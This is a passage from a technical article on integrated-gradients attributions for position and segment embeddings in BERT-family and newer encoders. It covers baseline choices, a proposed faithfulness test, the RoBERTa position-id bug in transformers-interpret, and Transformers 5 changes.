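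A token with a high position score and a low word score is likely to lower an explanation's faithfulness score in a masking test. Masking the word leaves its position vector unchanged, and the small change in output counts as proof that the token didn't matter. The perturbation tests of Bakish and colleagues have the same limitation, because they mask image patches and never positions alone.

Some tests leave out [SEP]. In their question-answering test, Sinha Roy and Kundu mask the top half of the tokens but never [SEP], because the model needs it to separate the question from the text. That is sensible, but it means the test can't be used to check whether a high score for [SEP] is faithful.

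Deletion tests have trouble even with word scores. Zaman and Belinkov compared many attribution methods and found that their comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly differed, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. They blame the unnatural texts that deletion produces. Their own test, which compares scores between translations, had a standard deviation of 0.25. But it wouldn't suit position scores either, because translation often moves words. A word's position score could rightly change as a result, and the test would count that change as a fault.

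These objections don't apply to the choice between a path before layer normalisation and one after it. With a matched baseline, both paths measure the effect of changing words, so deletion tests and planted words can compare them as well as any word scores. The experiment would be easy to run in Captum, by hooking the word table in one run and the whole embedding module in the other.

### A test that could

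Testing position scores requires a model that is known to use position. Bastings and colleagues write that their method extends easily to other shortcuts, as long as highlighting tokens can show them. They left out rules about position partly because a reader would struggle to spot one from a few highlighted tokens. Separate position scores would make such rules somewhat easier to spot.

Their ordered pair comes close to such a test, but it only checks whether both tokens rank at the top. It doesn't check whether the credit belongs to the words or to their positions, and as the example of "dog bites man" showed, that question has no single answer for word order. A better test would compare two models that read the same texts and follow different rules. Each text contains one of two markers, A or B, at either position 3 or position 12:

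| Model | A at 3 | A at 12 | B at 3 | B at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | Label 0 | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 1 |
| Position rule | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 0 | Label 1 |

Both models give label 0 to texts with A at position 3 and label 1 to texts with B at position 12, but for different reasons. All texts should have the same length, so that length can't reveal the label. Before computing any scores, one would check that replacing A with B changes only the first model's prediction, and that swapping the marker with the word at the other position changes only the second's.

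Both models should start from the same BERT and keep its three embedding tables frozen during fine-tuning. If they also use the same baseline, the word and position vectors move equally far in both models, so when integrated gradients is run jointly on the tables, only the average gradient *D* can differ. Each model's split between word and position would still depend on the baseline, but any difference in the split between the models would have to come from how they use the input.

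One would then score the marker under each path, with [MASK] as the baseline word throughout:

| Path | What to measure | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | How often the marker ranks first | A high rate in both models, though it can't tell the rules apart |
| Three tables, zero ids or average positions | The position's share of the marker's absolute scores | A clearly larger share in the model with the position rule |
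| Raw sum, same position baselines | How often the marker ranks first | A higher rate than for word vectors only |
| Normalised sum, same position baselines | How often the marker ranks first | A higher rate than for the raw sum |

The word-only path may well identify the marker in both models, because masking the marker also hides its position. If the joint run attributes the same share to position in both models, its position scores don't measure reliance on position, even if they look reasonable on real reviews.

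A segment version would use sentence pairs and make the label depend on which segment contains the marker. This is harder to set up because the model could also infer the segment from the marker's position or from [SEP]. The first sentence would have to vary in length so that the marker appears at the same positions in both segments. Some training examples would also need segment ids that disagree with [SEP], and their labels would have to follow the ids. If changing only the marker's segment id then flips the prediction, the model is using the segment vector, and a segment score should reflect that.

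## For which encoders does the question arise?

The question of whether position vectors should move along the path arises only for encoders that add them to the word vectors before the first layer, as BERT and many of its descendants do. Newer encoders usually include position in the attention calculation instead, either through vectors that represent the distance between two tokens (relative positions) or by rotating queries and keys (rotary positions).

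The table shows what the embedding module adds in the main encoder families. All of them apply layer normalisation afterwards, so each still requires a choice between a path before it and a path after it.

| Encoder | Vectors added for each token | What else there is to choose |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word, position, segment | Whether position and segment move |
| DistilBERT | Word, position | Whether position moves |
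| RoBERTa | Word, position, one segment vector shared by all tokens | Whether position moves |
| ALBERT, ELECTRA | Word, position, segment; a projection may follow | Whether position and segment move |
| DeBERTa v3 | Word | Nothing |
| ModernBERT | Word | Nothing |

### Close relatives of BERT

Hugging Face's documentation for Transformers 5.12 lists the same default tables for BERT as before, so everything said so far about BERT applies to current versions.

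DistilBERT has no segment table, so only [SEP] separates the two halves of a sentence pair. It has a position table, but its forward call accepted no position ids in the versions that users discussed in Lightrun's copy of the Captum thread. If the model adds position vectors to `inputs_embeds`, the user can still start from the raw sum w′ + p′ by supplying w′ + p′ − p, since the model adds p back. A straight path from that input to w then becomes the straight path from w′ + p′ to w + p. Older versions of DistilBERT passed the supplied vectors directly to the first layer without adding position vectors, so the user should first compare the two calls as described earlier.

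Like BERT, ALBERT uses absolute positions and two segment types by default, as shown in the settings reproduced in *sequence models.rst*, part of the documentation for the deep-learning toolkit EIR. But its word, position and segment vectors have only 128 numbers each. ALBERT normalises their sum, then widens it with a linear layer to the size of the main network, which is 768 in the base model. ELECTRA, an encoder trained to spot tokens that another network has replaced, does the same if the two widths differ. Its small version widens the sum from 128 to 256, while its base version needs no projection.

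The projection looks like one more place to start a path, but it makes no difference to the token scores. If *u* is the normalised sum and v = Wu + b is its projection, a straight line in *u* is also a straight line in *v*. With average gradients *D*ᵤ and *D*ᵥ,

$$(v - v') \cdot D_v = \big(W(u - u')\big) \cdot D_v = (u - u') \cdot W^{\top} D_v = (u - u') \cdot D_u .$$

### RoBERTa takes its positions from the word ids

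Hugging Face's *modeling_roberta.py* describes RoBERTa's embedding module as the same as BERT's "with a tiny tweak" in how it numbers positions. The tweak matters a good deal for IG. If the user passes no position ids, RoBERTa computes them from the word ids. PaddleNLP, another library with a version of RoBERTa, uses the same rule. Let *m* be 0 for a padding token and 1 for any other token, and let *k* be the id of the padding token, which is 1 in RoBERTa. Then

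$$\text{position}_t = k + m_t \sum_{j \le t} m_j .$$

The first real token therefore has position 2, and every padding token has position 1. Row 0 of the position table is never used.

Suppose a user explains the text "good film" with a baseline that keeps the start and end markers and replaces the words with padding:

| | Start marker | good | film | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
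| Position in the baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In BERT this would be a matched baseline. In RoBERTa the positions of both words change, and the end marker moves from position 5 to 3 because RoBERTa doesn't count the padding before it. Hooking the whole embedding module can therefore give the end marker a nonzero score even though the baseline keeps it. Hooking the word table gives the same scores as a matched baseline, but the convergence delta includes the constant gap described earlier.

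Passing the real position ids for both the input and the baseline solves the problem. Using the mask token instead of padding also solves it, because RoBERTa numbers mask tokens like ordinary tokens. If the user supplies vectors through `inputs_embeds`, RoBERTa has no token ids with which to identify padding, so it numbers all the vectors 2, 3, 4 and so on.

A zero-id baseline suits RoBERTa even less than BERT. It gives every token the position embedding in row 0, which RoBERTa doesn't use. This changes the start marker's position from 2 to 0, so its position score is not always zero, as it is in BERT.

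According to Hugging Face's documentation, RoBERTa has no segment ids, and the separator token divides the texts. The code still adds a segment vector to each token, but the segment table has only one row, so every token gets the same vector. The only valid baseline id selects that vector too, so all segment scores are zero.

### The fault in transformers-interpret

The package transformers-interpret had this problem. Users noticed that the scores it reported for RoBERTa models didn't match those the same models returned when called directly. According to the notes for version 0.8.1 on Ecosyste.ms, the package built its own word, position and segment ids to imitate the tokenizer's output. This worked for most BERT-based models, but the position ids were wrong for RoBERTa and apparently changed its predictions.

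The notes don't list the wrong ids. If the package counted from 0, as BERT does, each token got the vector two rows before its own. The start marker got the unused row 0, the first word got the padding row, and the second word got the start marker's row. All these rows exist, so the program ran without an error.

The fix was to stop passing position ids to certain architectures and let the model number its own tokens by the rule above. Pierse describes this as a workaround; the full solution would be for the package to build correct ids for RoBERTa. If the package's baseline contains padding tokens, its word scores are right but its convergence delta is wrong.

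vLLM, a library for running models efficiently, also has to deal with the same rule. It replaces the position ids it receives for RoBERTa because, according to a comment in its code, they must start after the padding id.

A completeness check can't reveal a fault like this. If the positions are wrong in both the input and the baseline, the attributions still add up to the difference between the two outputs, even though both outputs were computed with the wrong positions. To catch the fault, one can run the model on the tokenizer's output, run the function that the explainer uses on the same text, and compare all the logits, which should agree up to rounding. Comparing only the predicted labels isn't enough, because a wrong position or segment id may shift the probabilities without changing the label.

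This check would also catch the misplaced [SEP] in Captum's tutorial and the swapped arguments in TextAttack's notebook, if the errors change the output by more than rounding. It tests only the real input, but users can check the baseline by printing the position and segment ids that reach the embedding module.

### Encoders with only word vectors at the input

Microsoft designed its DeBERTa encoder around relative positions. Its code can add position and segment vectors at the input, but the released DeBERTa v3 models have both options turned off. Their embedding module looks up the word vector and normalises it.

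ModernBERT, released in December 2024, uses rotary positions and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation. It has no segment vectors. In a GitHub thread (2024) about adding the model to Hugging Face's library, a developer proposed a tokenizer that returns only word ids and an attention mask.

In these models the raw sum is just the word vector, so the word-only path and the path through the raw sum are the same. The path through the output of the embedding module differs from them only because of normalisation.

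If an encoder adds no position or segment vectors, an all-zero baseline for the word vectors makes the raw sum zero, which causes the numerical failure described earlier. The effect is weaker in ModernBERT because its constant ε is 10⁻⁵, far larger than BERT's 10⁻¹². If the numbers in a word vector have a standard deviation of 0.05, the normalised vector still reaches 85% of its final length at α = 0.1 and 95% at α = 0.2. IG then needs many steps near the start of the path, and most of the other steps contribute little.

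As in BERT, the remedy is a path through the normalised vectors. A user can pass word vectors through `inputs_embeds`, use zeros as their baseline, and hook the whole embedding module. ModernBERT's normalisation has no learned shift by default, so this path still starts at zero.

The vectors passed as `inputs_embeds` must come from the word embedding table, `tok_embeddings` in ModernBERT. In a first draft of the code, these vectors replaced the whole embedding module. SemanticDiff's *Add inputs_embeds param to ModernBertModel* records the correction, which normalises them as BERT does. Passing in the module's own output would therefore normalise it twice.

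Captum fills in zeros when no baseline is given. Zero is the padding token's id in BERT, but ModernBERT's padding token has id 50283, so the default baseline for ModernBERT isn't a row of padding.

The library has since gained more encoders of this kind. The March 2026 release notes, *New Model additions*, describe Jina Embeddings v3 as an XLM-RoBERTa design that uses rotary positions instead of absolute ones. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists GTE, a BERT-style encoder that also replaces absolute positions with rotary ones, in September and UltraBERT, which accepts up to 32,768 tokens, in October.

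Encoders with rotary positions may still have segment vectors. A fix listed for version 5.17 concerns how rotary encoders look up their segment vectors, so at least some of them have a segment table. If that table has two rows, the choice about segments is the same as in BERT. There is no choice to make if it has only one row, as in RoBERTa, because the segment vector can't vary.

### What a position score would need

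In DeBERTa, the attention score between two tokens includes products of each token's content with a vector for the distance between them. All layers share one table of these distance vectors. IG could interpolate the vectors, but each attribution would then belong to a distance, such as "two places to the left", and combine the effects of every pair of tokens that far apart. Captum can't interpolate them with a simple hook, because DeBERTa reads the table's weights directly instead of calling the table as a module.

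Rotary encoders have no position vectors at all. Each layer multiplies the query of token *i* by a rotation matrix *R*ᵢ whose angles grow in proportion to *i*, and does the same with the keys. In the attention score, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance:

$$(R_i q_i)^{\top}(R_j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j .$$

A method that scores position must therefore work inside every attention layer, as the relevance rules of Bakish and colleagues do.

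Rotation does allow something that BERT's table doesn't. There is no row 2.5 in a table, but a token can be rotated by the angle for position 2.5, so the position number itself can serve as the input to IG. Let every token start at the same position *c* and move in a straight line to its real position *i*. If *D*ᵢ is the average gradient with respect to that token's position number, its score is

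$$A_i = (i - c)\,D_i .$$

All tokens share one position at the starting point, which removes word order, as a zero-id baseline does in BERT. Here, however, the output doesn't depend on which position they share, because all distances between tokens are zero.

The scores of individual tokens do depend on c. Suppose two tokens at positions 0 and 4 have average gradients of −0.05 and 0.05. With c = 0 they score 0 and 0.2, with c = 4 they score 0.2 and 0, and with c = 2 they score 0.1 each. The total is always 0.2 because shifting all the tokens together doesn't change the model's output, so the gradients sum to zero. The total effect of spreading the tokens out is therefore well defined, but its division among them is arbitrary, because the model uses the distance between two tokens rather than the position of either one.

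### Changes in Transformers version 5

Through version 4 of the transformers library, BERT could use relative positions. With that setting, the embedding module skipped the position vectors, and each attention layer had its own table of distance vectors. Version 5, released in January 2026, removed the option from BERT-like models because few official models used it. The release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, recommend staying on version 4 for models that need it.

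Three other changes in the same release can affect an explanation:

- All models now accept extra keyword arguments in their forward call. A model that has no use for position ids may therefore ignore them where it used to stop with an error, and every position score would be zero. Calling the model with two different sets of position ids shows whether they have any effect.
- Models now load in the precision in which they were saved, where the library used to convert them to 32-bit numbers. IG adds up many small gradients, and a 16-bit format such as bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding can then produce a convergence delta that more steps don't shrink, so it's safer to request 32-bit numbers when loading the model.
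- The settings for rotary positions are now in `config.rope_parameters`. ModernBERT can have different settings for layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, so code that changes the rotations has to handle the two types separately.
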